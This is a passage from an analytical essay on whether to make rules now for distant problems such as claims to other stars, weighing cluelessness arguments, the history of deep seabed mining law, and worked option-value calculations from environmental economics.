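Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill have replied that being unaware of some possibilities is not fundamentally different from ordinary uncertainty, which also involves missing information. DiGiovanni answers that an uncertain person can still say which outcomes she is trading off. A planner could add a catch-all outcome called "something else", but she would have to decide how good or bad it was. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have defended estimating this from the unforeseen consequences of similar past decisions. That might work well for a new drug or pesticide, but there are hardly any decisions similar to a star treaty, and nobody has seen the long-run consequences of those.

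DiGiovanni thinks that once someone discovers one unknown consideration, we can no longer assume that the others cancel out the way the stories about the old lady do. The planner who learns about copying has reason to suspect that her rule contains other mistakes of the same kind. She may also find reasons to be more optimistic, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two balanced exactly.

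Some of DiGiovanni's critics think he gives up too early on judging long-run effects. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes a difficult question from one on which nobody could form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigated, and calls it "wildly premature" to conclude that the long-run effects of our acts are beyond all judgement. DiGiovanni also discusses Lewis's suggestion that people's intuitions about which act is better only have to be slightly more reliable than chance to be useful. He replies that nobody has direct evidence that they are, and that such intuitions may reflect which ideas happened to occur to people first. In August 2026, the EA Forum held an online event, *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, for objections to his work.

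The critics' distinction matters for the timing of a rule. A planner today may well be clueless about a star treaty, but someone a year away from launching the first probes may not be. She will know what the probes can do, and probably whether the settlers can copy themselves. DiGiovanni's argument is strongest against rules made long before then.

### Thorstad's milder conclusion

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts much of this pessimism about prediction but draws a different lesson from it, arguing that the far future should determine far fewer decisions than longtermists suppose. He thinks the expected long-run benefit of most options is small, so nearer effects should usually decide.

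One of his reasons is that large, lasting effects are rare. Half a century after American bombers attacked Japan and Vietnam, the cities they hit hardest were no poorer or less populated, by standard measures, than the places they hit least. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some studies do find lasting effects, such as lower trust today in the parts of Africa that the slave trade hit hardest, but he considers such findings too few to change his view.

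Another reason is what Thorstad calls "washing out", meaning that possible good and bad effects cancel in expectation. This differs from "washout" as used so far, which means that later events override a rule. On a popular view, someone who knows nothing about an act's long-run value should start by treating good and bad effects of any given size as equally likely. If she then finds only weak evidence, she should stay close to where she started. Thorstad concedes that complete symmetry may be the wrong assumption in Greaves's complex cases, but he thinks even rough symmetry would produce a good deal of cancelling.

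He adds that people can choose only among the options they have thought of. There may be seventeen children somewhere for whom saving their sight on exactly the right days would change history for the better, but no donor could find them. Likewise, there may be a treaty text that would reliably improve the next million years, but a diplomat who hasn't thought of it can't choose it.

Thorstad allows that the far future may sometimes be decisive. His example is the Space Guard Survey, an American effort that has mapped about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. An asteroid of that size hits Earth about once every 600,000 years. He supposes that an undetected one would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction and that the survey gives a century of warning. Using a low estimate of ten trillion future people, he puts the cost at about $7 per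 expected life saved, compared with several thousand dollars for good charities that help people now.

The $7 figure seems to be a mistake. The inputs he lists give about $42,000 per life, and leaving out the odds of an impact gives $7. On his low estimate of the future population, then, the charities would save more lives per dollar than the survey. The survey would still do far better on the higher estimates, some of which are vastly larger. So even in this favourable case, the better choice depends on how many people one expects to live in the future.

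The survey is still a much better bet than a star treaty in one respect, because its direction is fairly clear. People know roughly how often asteroids hit Earth, and hardly anyone would prefer not to see one coming. But tracking asteroids may lead people to develop ways of deflecting them, and those could be more dangerous than the asteroids.

### How good long-range forecasts are

Better forecasts would weaken all these arguments. Thorstad reports that few studies have checked forecasts made even 20 or 30 years ahead. He lists half a dozen on particular fields, including one by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, and calls the record mixed, with reasonable accuracy in some areas but not in others. He knows of no studies of forecasts over centuries outside a few narrow scientific fields. Nobody can check a forecast for 2300 until then, so this evidence will improve slowly.

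Economists and risk analysts seem to agree that such forecasts are hard. According to Thorstad, very few of them are willing to make predictions centuries ahead. When governments or companies ask for advice on very long-term risks, analysts increasingly list the risks and ways to manage them without estimating how likely each risk is. Thorstad acknowledges that some of this reluctance may reflect professional caution rather than a considered view that the forecasts would fail.

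Predicting events is also easier than predicting whether they will be good. A forecaster who correctly predicted that nobody would own Alpha Centauri in 2300 still wouldn't know whether people were better off as a result. This can be hard to judge even in hindsight. Rome's sack of Carthage helped shape Western civilisation, and Thorstad thinks it is still very hard to say whether that was good or bad.

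He borrows a simple model from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson to show how much a person should trust a noisy forecast. She starts with a spread of possible values centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. The forecast contains a random error with standard deviation ε. She should then multiply the forecast by

D = 1 / (1 + ε²/σ²)

Suppose σ is 100 units and a forecaster predicts that a star treaty would do 100 units of good. If the forecast's typical error is also 100 units, D is 1/2 and she should expect 50 units of good. If the typical error is 1,000 units, D is 1/101 and she should expect about 1 unit, with about a 50.4% chance that the treaty does good.

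In this model, a bad forecast brings her estimate closer to zero but never changes its direction. She always has a slight reason to prefer one option, though a modest near-term drawback could easily outweigh it. Mogensen and DiGiovanni would say that she wasn't justified in centring her beliefs on zero. For them, the long-run effects remain enormous and their direction undetermined. Much of the disagreement with Thorstad is about whether that starting point is reasonable, and a better record of forecasts wouldn't settle it.

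### Whether doubt is a reason not to govern

Cluelessness by itself favours neither governing nor leaving things alone. A government may be unable to tell whether signing a star treaty would do more good than harm, but refusing to sign also has unknown long-run effects. Refusing changes which people are born, and it may let the first country with a fast enough ship set the precedent. Greaves's three conditions still hold if signing and refusing are swapped. Similarly, Mogensen's planner had no ground for preferring either the ban or its absence.

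If the only argument for a treaty is that it will improve the far future, and nobody can tell whether it will, the argument fails. Opponents who claim that the treaty will make the far future worse face the same problem.

Negotiating a treaty takes years of diplomats' time. That is a good argument against gambling on one if the long-run effects cancel, as they do in Greaves's simple cases and roughly do in Thorstad's model, because that time is then the main thing left to consider. The argument fails on Mogensen's account, where a small certain loss can't settle the matter any more than a small certain benefit could. A critic who wants to conclude "don't govern" is therefore better off with the milder version of the argument, in which the long-run effects cancel.

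In a different reply, a reader commenting on DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* argued that if people really are clueless, nothing follows about what to do, so they may as well do what they would have done if they weren't. This doesn't favour restraint either, because supporters and opponents of the treaty would both keep their positions.

### Ways to act without knowing

A default of restraint needs some other justification. A reasonable one is that rules bind people who didn't agree to them, so perhaps anyone who wants to impose a rule should first show that it will help. DiGiovanni stresses that cluelessness about total consequences leaves other moral norms intact, such as honesty and compassion, and a norm against binding people without good reason could be another. But someone still has to decide what restraint means in a given case. Repealing the Outer Space Treaty's ban on claims would also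 have unknown long-run effects, so a default of restraint would probably keep that early rule in place.

Another approach is to rely on nearer effects and set the rest aside. In simple cases this follows from Greaves's argument, because the rest cancels out. In complex cases it doesn't, and people need some other reason to ignore effects that might be far larger than the ones they are counting. DiGiovanni leaves open whether they can have such a reason, but says that if they can, they should arguably work on near-term problems. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for consequentialists*, is more optimistic, arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences and that people have good reason to follow them. That would help with a rule on lunar mining, which has near-term effects and somewhat resembles rules people have tried on Earth. It would help much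 less with a treaty on other stars, which would have hardly any near-term effects if signed now.

Some acts look good on almost any view of the future, and the most obvious is gaining knowledge. Later people could use it whether they wanted strict property rights in space or none, and it might reveal a consideration that overturns current conclusions. Thorstad is more guarded. He says research easily fixes ignorance that a few hours in a library would cure, but its value against deeper ignorance depends on how likely it is to find good new options. Research also has side effects, since a widely read study of how to claim a star could persuade a government to try it before a rival does.

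Even so, a modest research programme seems easier to defend than a treaty. Its near-term benefits are fairly predictable, and funders can stop paying for it if it goes badly. Nobody knows whether its unforeseen effects would be good on balance, as DiGiovanni would point out, but the same is true of cancelling it.

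## How an early rule can close off better options

A planner who can't tell whether a star treaty would do good or harm has no reason yet to call it harmful. Critics who call it harmful usually compare it with the treaty that people nearer the time could write, rather than trying to predict its total effects. They argue that the later treaty would probably be better and that the early one would obstruct it.

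### The argument in four premises

That argument has four premises:

1. The early rule will still be in force when people need to decide the question.
2. Those people will know more than the rule's authors did.
3. A rule made in ignorance is probably worse than the one they would make.
4. Without the early rule, they would still have the chance to make their own.

The argument fails if any of these four claims is false. Someone who gives each claim an independent 70% chance of being true should give all four together only a 24% chance. That might still be enough to worry about if the loss would be permanent.

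Most rules don't last, so an early rule may not last either. It is also hard to argue both that the rule will last and that later people could make a rule of their own, since states able to agree on a good treaty could normally use it to replace a bad one. The early treaty is an obstacle only if it has made agreement harder, perhaps because amendments need unanimous consent or because some states would now lose something if it were replaced.

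A rule can also survive because nobody gets round to replacing it. In 1980 the United States passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which lets the government license mining in international waters. Alberts and Alegría explain in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that the act was an interim measure while countries negotiated the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States never ratified the Convention, and 46 years later it still relies on the act.

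Later people will almost certainly know more about starships, but they may not know more about what is right. *Prognostic uncertainty and accountability, moral uncertainty and ‘value lock-in’* (2025) treats doubt about the distant future separately from moral uncertainty, which is doubt about which ethical theory to follow. A diplomat in 2200 may know how fast a probe can travel and still have no better idea than we do of what a digital mind is owed. The premise that later people will know more is therefore strongest for rules that depend on facts.

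Better-informed people can also make worse rules, because they know how to profit from them. By 1945 the United States had recognised that its continental shelf held valuable minerals, and President Truman proclaimed American sovereignty over all of them without any international agreement (Löf, Ericsson and Löf, 2022, *Marine mining and its potential implications for low- and middle-income countries*). Negotiators who didn't yet know which coasts were rich in minerals might have written a fairer rule.

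The League of Nations had already tried to settle legal rights over the oceans at a conference in The Hague in 1930, but the delegates adopted no convention. After Truman's proclamation, Mexico and Panama made their own claims within the year, and Argentina, Chile and Peru followed by 1947. Eventually every Latin American country with a coastline had done so. Anyone proposing a general rule after that had to accommodate governments with claims to defend. 80,000 Hours raises a similar worry about space, where an uncoordinated rush could leave the most expansionist groups in charge and be harder to get out of than into. So the last premise can fail because opportunities to act don't always last.

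### How early rules do harm

People who gain from a rule will defend it, even if nobody would choose it today. Suppose a treaty in 2030 gave every country a share of the nearest thousand solar systems in proportion to its population. No ship could reach them, but governments might trade their shares or borrow against them. A century later, anyone with a better scheme would have to buy out the holders.

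The deep seabed offers a partial example. In 2011 and 2012, the International Seabed Authority, which manages minerals outside national waters, granted exploration contracts to two companies that are now subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), a commission of the Authority singled out both subsidiaries for possible breaches of contract, and they sued. In July 2026 the international chamber for such disputes, using this power for the first time, ordered the Authority to give them information and treat them fairly. So far the companies have won only fair procedure, which is reasonable to require. But if the Authority wanted to change course, it would now have to deal with contract-holders who can take it to court.

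An early rule can also prevent the experiments that would have shown people what the rule should contain. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, that each person holds a small part of it, and that no planner can collect it all.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticised the policy of forbidding anything until someone has shown that it is safe, because people learn which dangers are real largely by making small mistakes and correcting them. The policy analyst Adam Thierer built on this argument in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), proposing that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm would follow.

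Diamond mining off Namibia developed roughly as these writers would expect. Löf and colleagues report that Johann Vivier, a local entrepreneur, was the first to successfully suck diamonds off the seabed, at a depth of about 20 metres, in the early 1960s. Samuel Collins, a Texan who knew offshore oil and gas, bought the business and put recovery plants on barges. He recovered 51,000 gem-quality diamonds in 1962 but then ran into technical and financial trouble, and De Beers took over. It stopped mining in 1971, kept exploring, and resumed mining in 1990. By the end of the 2010s, offshore mining supplied three-quarters of Namibia's diamonds. A regulator in 1960 could hardly have known that the industry needed someone with offshore oil experience, and a rule requiring proven equipment would probably have kept Collins out.

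Trial and error works only if people can recover from the errors. Polymetallic nodules, lumps of metal-rich rock that lie loose on the deep seabed, take several million years to grow a centimetre, so a company that strips a stretch of seabed as an experiment can't put it back. Launching self-replicating probes as an experiment would be much worse. A ban on claiming other stars doesn't stop any useful trials at present, because nobody can carry one out.

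People who write a rule also have to sort the world into categories that later facts may not fit. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) gives the example of the 1972 London Convention, a treaty on dumping waste at sea. Its parties left out discharges from seabed mining because they assumed a separate seabed regime would govern them. The United States never joined that regime, so waste from a mine it licensed could fall outside both treaties. Mathlouthi argues that the gap is only partial, because customary international law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution and assess environmental impacts in advance. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on "national appropriation" could have a similar gap if the first settlers are companies or digital minds with no nation behind them.

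The same thing can happen to values. Value lock-in means fixing one generation's moral outlook for a very long time, and well-meaning people can cause it. *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling*, an essay on the EA Forum, imagines that people in the nineteenth century could have permanently shaped our world to fit their values. They might have locked in their views on women, colonies and animals, believing they were helping us. The essay recommends acting like a gardener rather than an architect, preparing the soil without knowing exactly what will grow.

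Some options are worth closing off permanently. If nineteenth-century abolitionists had found a way to make abolition irreversible, few people today would complain about the lost option. Value lock-in is dangerous because people can't reliably tell which of their convictions later generations will share, as with abolition, and which they will reject, as with empire. That is one reason some philosophers want a long period of reflection before anyone makes permanent choices about space. It also suggests that a narrow ban on something nearly everyone condemns is safer than a full set of rules for how settlers should live.

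Finally, the remedy may be dangerous. 80,000 Hours quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, who warned that prematurely deploying a system for moving asteroids might create "a new category of danger that dwarfs that posed by the objects themselves". Any system that can push an asteroid away from Earth may make it easier to push one towards Earth. Far more asteroids could be misused this way than would hit Earth on their own. Ignoring Earth's gravity, about a hundred pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre for every one that hits it.

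A treaty that required countries to build a deflection system long before they needed it could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. 80,000 Hours doesn't expect this to become a significant threat soon, and suggests that countries could monitor deflection technology jointly or require its owners to carry liability insurance.

### Losses that nobody sees

When an early rule closes off a better option, the loss is hard to notice. Drug regulation has a milder version of this problem. Families complain when a regulator approves a medicine that makes patients ill, but when it delays a good one, some patients die who would have lived, and most of their families never learn that a drug could have saved them. In long-run governance, the better option may never be developed at all. If a treaty discouraged people from working out a better way to share a solar system, nobody would know what they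 had missed. Economists can put a value on waiting when they can list the options it preserves, but that list can't include ideas nobody has had.

Officials therefore have little reason to worry about such losses. *Prognostic uncertainty and accountability, moral uncertainty and ‘value lock-in’* raises the question of how anyone could hold policymakers accountable for long-term effects that they had little means of predicting. Holding them accountable is even harder when the effect is that something didn't happen.

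Supporters of early rules can make the same complaint. If a ban on claiming stars prevents a war in 2250, nobody will see that war either. A planner who allows for unseen losses should also allow for unseen prevented disasters, and she can't infer which are larger from the fact that both are unseen.

When one country forbids a technology and its neighbour allows it, people in the first country can sometimes see what they are missing. A rule that covers the whole world removes that comparison, which is a reason to be more careful with global treaties than with national laws. The seabed is a useful case partly because its global rules stop at the edge of national waters, so some comparison is still possible.

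### Mining the deep seabed

In 1965 the American engineer John Mero published a book claiming that a tenth of the ocean's nodules would supply enough metal for thousands of years. Two years later Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, called in a speech for "an effective international regime" for the seabed, Carbon Brief reports. He wanted states to treat its resources as the common heritage of mankind.

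Many people expected the industry to start soon. Löf and colleagues quote a 1971 claim that companies had demonstrated the deposits, the mining system and the extraction process, and Mero's 1977 prediction that full-scale production was five to ten years away. Metal supplies on land looked less secure because former colonies were nationalising their mines and forming exporters' organisations, and an influential report for the Club of Rome had wrongly predicted serious shortages in the coming decades.

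If the forecasts had been right, the handful of rich countries with the technology would have taken most of the wealth from seabed mining. The negotiators of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea tried to prevent this with detailed economic rules. The rules provided for an international mining company, the Enterprise, and required member states to fund its first mine. They also set terms for transferring mining technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries, and limited seabed production to protect mines on land.

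The seabed mining industry didn't develop as expected. Interest faded in the 1980s, revived around 2010 when metal prices were high, and faded again when they fell. Löf and colleagues attribute this mostly to costs. Mines on land could meet demand, and the equipment for working under several kilometres of water was unproven. In the assessments they cite, nodule collectors still scored only 4 or 5 on a standard nine-point scale of technical readiness.

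By 1994 states had accepted that the forecasts were wrong. In the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (the Convention's chapter on seabed mining), they told the Authority to take account of "the prolonged delay in commercial deep seabed mining". They cancelled the obligation to fund the Enterprise, which would now start with joint ventures. They replaced the production limits with "sound commercial principles", and said that developing countries should obtain mining technology on the open market or through joint ventures. They also reserved a seat on the Authority's governing council for the country with the largest economy when the Convention took effect, which was the United States, in case it wished to join.

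Formally, the new agreement was only meant to "implement" the Convention, but its terms prevailed wherever the two conflicted. It applied provisionally from 16 November 1994, the day the Convention came into force, so the original economic terms never governed any mining.

States kept the principle that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind and barred later amendments from changing it. They also replaced the review timetable in the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, which had scheduled a review conference for fifteen years after commercial production began. Production still hasn't begun, so that conference would be at least fifteen years away.

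The regime remains unfinished. *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), from RIFS, a sustainability research institute in Potsdam, reports that negotiations on commercial mining rules will continue into 2027, and lists the Enterprise as "still in development". The Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001 but has never authorised mining, and Alberts and Alegría report that no company has asked it to. They add that 46 countries want to slow or halt the industry. *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, says much of the debate has been about whether anyone knows enough to write the rules.

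The United States, meanwhile, is trying to start mining without the Authority. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that an American rule in January 2026 let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining at the same time. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day, for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. Part of that area overlaps with the contracts that its sister companies hold from the Authority, so the group is defending its rights under the international regime while seeking permission to mine outside it.

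The Metals Company says in *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) that it expects a decision on certification, which comes before the permit, by mid-December 2026, and that it could have the permit about a year after the update. Tomassoni (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres of American federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

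### How much harm the seabed regime did

The case seems to support the critics, because negotiators wrote detailed rules for an industry that didn't exist, relied on bad forecasts, and had to discard much of the result twelve years later.

But the rules probably didn't stop the industry. If they had, companies would probably have mined in national waters, where the Convention's mining terms didn't apply. Japan has carried out trial mining near Okinawa, and Papua New Guinea granted a permit for the Solwara 1 project, which hasn't gone ahead. Löf and colleagues found no commercial deep-seabed mining in national waters or anywhere else. The comparison isn't perfect, because the best nodule fields lie in international waters and Solwara 1 involves a different kind of deposit. But it suggests that cost and technology mattered more than law.

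The revision also counts against the premise that early rules persist. States replaced the economic terms before they ever applied, and may have found this easy partly because no mining company was yet making money under them. Mistakes in a star treaty drafted long before settlement might be equally easy to correct. The common-heritage principle and the institutions survived, but these are harder to call mistakes. Negotiators could have weakened the principle in 1994 and chose to protect it.

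Waiting probably would not have given later negotiators a clean slate either. The American act was already in place in 1980, and the United States issued four exploration licences under it in 1984, two of which are still active. Without the Convention, other industrial countries might have relied on similar laws, leaving today's negotiators with a patchwork of national claims.

The clearest example of a harmful rule comes from the 1994 revision itself, which was meant to keep states from blocking mining by never finishing the regulations. Once a country asks for the regulations on behalf of a company that intends to mine, the council must complete them within two years. If it misses the deadline and the company has applied, then under the agreement's wording the council must still consider the company's plan and provisionally approve it. Nauru used this provision in June 2021, and the deadline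 passed in 2023 without regulations. A measure against deadlock thus became a way to press for mining before the environmental rules were ready, though nobody has yet submitted an application to the Authority that would test the provision.

The case only partly supports the premise that later people know more. By 1994 negotiators knew much more about the market than their predecessors had, but more than thirty years later governments still disagree about whether they understand the deep sea well enough to regulate mining there. People could learn about the market at little expense by waiting, because anyone could see that no mines had opened, whereas learning about the ecology required expeditions and experiments that someone had to fund.

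One case can't establish how often early rules do harm, and the seabed rules may have been unusually easy to revise because the industry was so late. If Mero had been right about the 1980s, companies and governments would have built their plans around the original terms, and revising those terms would have been much harder.

### Whether a rule can be both futile and harmful

The seabed regime's production limits disappeared before they had any effect, so they support the claim that early rules are futile rather than the claim that they bind the future. A critic who expects a star treaty to disappear without any lasting effect can't also argue that it would cause harm for the next million years.

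The two objections are compatible if the critic is unsure how long the treaty will last. Suppose it has a 90% chance of disappearing and a 10% chance of surviving and doing 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units, plus whatever the negotiations cost. But the more confident the critic is that the treaty will disappear, the less harm she can expect from it. If the chance of survival is only 1%, the expected harm falls to 1 unit, plus the same negotiation costs.

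The futility and harm objections reinforce each other only if bad rules tend to outlast good ones. Suppose a planner thinks a treaty has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad. If it survives, a good treaty does 10 units of good and a bad one does 10 units of harm. If either kind has a 10% chance of surviving, the expected value is +0.4 units. Now suppose beneficiaries defend bad treaties, so that these survive 20% of the time, while good ones survive only 5% of the time. The expected value falls to −0.25 units. Making the treaty is then a mistake on average, even though it is probably good and has about a 90% chance of disappearing, because 63% of the treaties that survive are bad.

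Barrett and Schmidt's claim that institutions persist because they work would reverse this. If good treaties survived 20% of the time and bad ones 5%, the expected value would be +1.25 units. Nobody has data showing which pattern holds for rules about distant problems, and it probably depends on what the rules do. A treaty that hands out property gives the owners a reason to defend it, even if it is unfair. A treaty that only bans claims has no owners to defend it, though countries without spaceships might do so to stop others getting ahead.

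A short-lived rule can also do harm before it lapses. If a ban on offshore diamond mining had lasted from 1960 to 1990, Namibia would have lost decades of experiments. A temporary delay in settling other stars matters much less. 80,000 Hours quotes Bostrom's point that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. In his view, the risk of settlement going badly matters far more than a late start. A temporary rule could still do great harm if something irreversible happened while it was in force, such as a launch of probes carrying the wrong instructions.

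A rule can do damage even if it never takes effect. The Reagan administration refused to sign the Convention in 1982 because of its mining terms. In 1994 the United States helped negotiate and signed an agreement that removed most of the terms it had objected to, but it still hasn't ratified the Convention. If the original terms hardened American opposition, they helped cause the current contest over the seabed even though they never governed a mine. This is hard to prove, because American opponents have had other objections since, and the country might have stayed out anyway. Anyone making this kind of argument against a star treaty doesn't need to show that the treaty would last, but does need to explain which countries it would drive away and why a later offer wouldn't win them back.

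## A worked calculation of what waiting is worth

An early rule can be better than never having a rule and still be worse than waiting. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land developed a way to calculate the difference.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) opens with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated an uncertain matter as certain. The paper considers land that someone could develop now or later, where development is permanent and people learn more about its benefits over time. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*, published the same year, analyses the same kind of choice. Both papers conclude that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay.

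Option value is the extra worth of a choice that lets one decide later with better information. Fisher (1997) sets out a two-period version of the calculation in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a dam across a wild valley has a 70% chance of being good. A good dam brings 10 units of benefit in the first period and 50 later, while a bad one does 10 units of harm in the first period and 90 later. Leaving the valley alone is worth 0.

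Building now is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12 units on average. If the government postpones the decision and expects to learn nothing, it will build in the second period at the same odds, which is worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 90 = 8, so it should build now. But if waiting one period would reveal whether the dam is good, the government can avoid building a bad one, and postponing is worth 0.7 × 50 = 35. The option value is the difference between 35 and 8, or 27 units.

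In symbols, where D is the later benefit of development, P is the later benefit of preservation and E means the average over the possible outcomes,

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

In the first term the government picks the better option after learning the truth, while in the second it has to pick based on the averages. The difference can never be negative, because the government can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. It also doesn't depend on the government disliking risk. Economists in the early 1970s also used "option value" for a different quantity, which does depend on attitudes to risk and can be negative, so many economists call Arrow and Fisher's version "quasi-option value".

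A positive option value doesn't always justify waiting. If the dam had a 95% chance of being good, the option value would be 4.5 units, but building at once would be worth 52 and waiting to learn only 47.5. With these payoffs, the government should build immediately if that chance is above about 91%.

Fisher also showed that the formula is equivalent to one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had used for business investment, in which a firm can delay building a factory until it knows what its product will sell for. The firm gains from waiting only because it learns the price while it can still decide whether to build.

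### Four ways to treat one activity

The dam is permanent, but a government can often stop an activity it has allowed, and may find a ban hard to lift. Take an activity with the same payoffs as the dam and an even chance of being good or bad. Let q be the chance that a bad activity is too entrenched to stop by the end of one period. Let L be the chance that people learn whether the activity is good or bad while a ban is in force, and s the chance that an attempt to repeal the ban fails.

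| Choice | If the activity is good | If the activity is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never govern | 60 | −100 | −20 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 60 | −10 − 90q | 25 − 45q |
| Provisional ban | 50L(1 − s) | 0 | 25L(1 − s) |

If nobody ever governs the activity, it yields 10 + 50 = 60 or −10 − 90 = −100, for an average of −20. A permanent ban yields 0 either way. A planner who thinks she must choose between these options today should choose the ban.

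Suppose instead that the government allows the activity for one period, which reveals whether it is good or bad. A good activity continues and yields 60. A bad one does 10 units of harm before the government tries to stop it. The attempt fails with probability q, in which case the activity does another 90 units of harm. The value of waiting is the average of 60 and −10 − 90q, which is 25 − 45q. Waiting beats the permanent ban if q is below 25/45, or about 0.56.

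A government that imposes a provisional ban and reconsiders after one period loses the first period's benefits if the activity is good. It then learns the truth with chance L and, if it does, repeals the ban with chance 1 − s, so a good activity yields 50L(1 − s) on average. A bad activity yields 0 because the government keeps the ban. The government also keeps the ban if it learns nothing, because lifting it would yield 50 or −90 with equal chances, an average of −20. Since the activity is equally likely to be good or bad, the provisional ban is worth 25L(1 − s).

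If q is 0.3, waiting is worth 11.5 units. If s is 0.2 and L is 0.8, the provisional ban is worth 16 and is the best of the four options. If L is 0.5 instead, the ban is worth 10 and waiting is better. With these values of q and s, the two are worth the same when L is 0.575. More generally, the provisional ban is better than waiting when L(1 − s) is greater than 1 − 1.8q.

### Learning during a ban

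L depends on what people need to find out. During a moratorium on mining, scientists can survey the deep seabed, but they can't observe how a full-size mine affects it. Namibia's offshore diamond miners learned mostly by trying, so a ban there would have had a low L.

Funding research can raise L. If a programme raised it from 0.5 to 0.8, the best available choice would change from waiting, worth 11.5 units, to the provisional ban, worth 16. The programme would be worth funding if it cost less than 4.5 units. Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, notes that models in which planners only update their beliefs as data come in leave out deliberate learning of this kind, and this omission may bias their results.

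A government can also allow a small amount of the activity. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) found that some standard conclusions need modifying when people can choose any level of development rather than all or nothing. In this example, suppose a small trial reveals the truth and has only a 5% chance of entrenching the activity. That trial is worth 25 − 45 × 0.05 = 22.75 units, more than full permission or either ban. But some harms appear only at full scale, and a trial too small to reveal them would lose much of this advantage.

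Until people can reach other solar systems, a ban on claiming them hardly slows learning, and q is close to zero. Waiting is then better by this calculation, because a ban adds only the risk that repeal will fail. The case for waiting weakens as the first launches approach, or if states might lose the chance to agree on a ban in the meantime. The planner should include that possibility in q, which covers every reason she might be unable to stop the activity later.

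### Two opposed irreversibilities

In Arrow and Fisher's valley, q is 1 and s is 0, because nobody can undo the development but anyone can end the preservation. Waiting is then worth −20, the same as never governing, and the provisional ban is worth 25L. If q is 0 and s is 1, the activity is easy to stop but the ban is impossible to lift, so the provisional ban is worth 0 and waiting is worth 25. Irreversibility therefore does not always favour caution, because the ban itself can be irreversible.

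In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) describes the same conflict in pollution control. A power company that has installed scrubbers to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores the value of waiting to find out, which biases it towards adopting the policy. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and some damage to ecosystems is permanent, so acting early avoids harm that can't be reversed later. Pindyck calls this a "sunk benefit". Ordinary analysis also ignores this benefit, which biases it against adopting the policy.

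Neither bias always outweighs the other. Pindyck describes a 1992 model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which pollution is permanent and people learn about its harm between periods. Faster learning means that people should pollute less at the start if pollution controls have no sunk cost, but it could mean they should pollute more or less if part of the cost is sunk. In 1996 Kolstad suggested that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more room to respond to what people learn. Alistair and David Ulph found in 1997 that the general conditions economists had used to determine the direction of the effect don't directly apply to global warming, where emissions accumulate.

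Pindyck's own model gives an estimate of how large the effect of sunk costs could be. A government chooses when to pay a one-off cost to end emissions of a pollutant permanently, while the harm done by each unit of the pollutant fluctuates at random. Without uncertainty, the government should act once the harm it would avoid equals the cost. With uncertainty, it should wait until the harm per unit is b/(b − 1) times this break-even level, where b is a number above 1 that falls as the fluctuations grow. If the discount rate is 4% a year and the harm has no trend, this factor is about 1.4 when volatility is 10% a year, 2 when it is 20%, and about 3.7 when it is 40%.

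The more persistent the pollution, the lower the level of harm at which the government should act. At the same discount rate, the harm that justifies acting on a pollutant that never disperses is two-thirds of the harm that justifies acting on one that disperses at 2% a year. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) treats the two pressures as separate thresholds, one environmental and one economic.

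For rules about distant problems, s probably depends a good deal on what the rule does. It would be high for a treaty that handed out shares of solar systems, since the owners would defend them, and probably lower for a plain ban on claims.

### When the prospect of learning calls for caution

The 1992 Rio Declaration states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. People often argue instead that a government should wait because scientists will soon know more. Economists have tried to work out when the declaration's advice is right.

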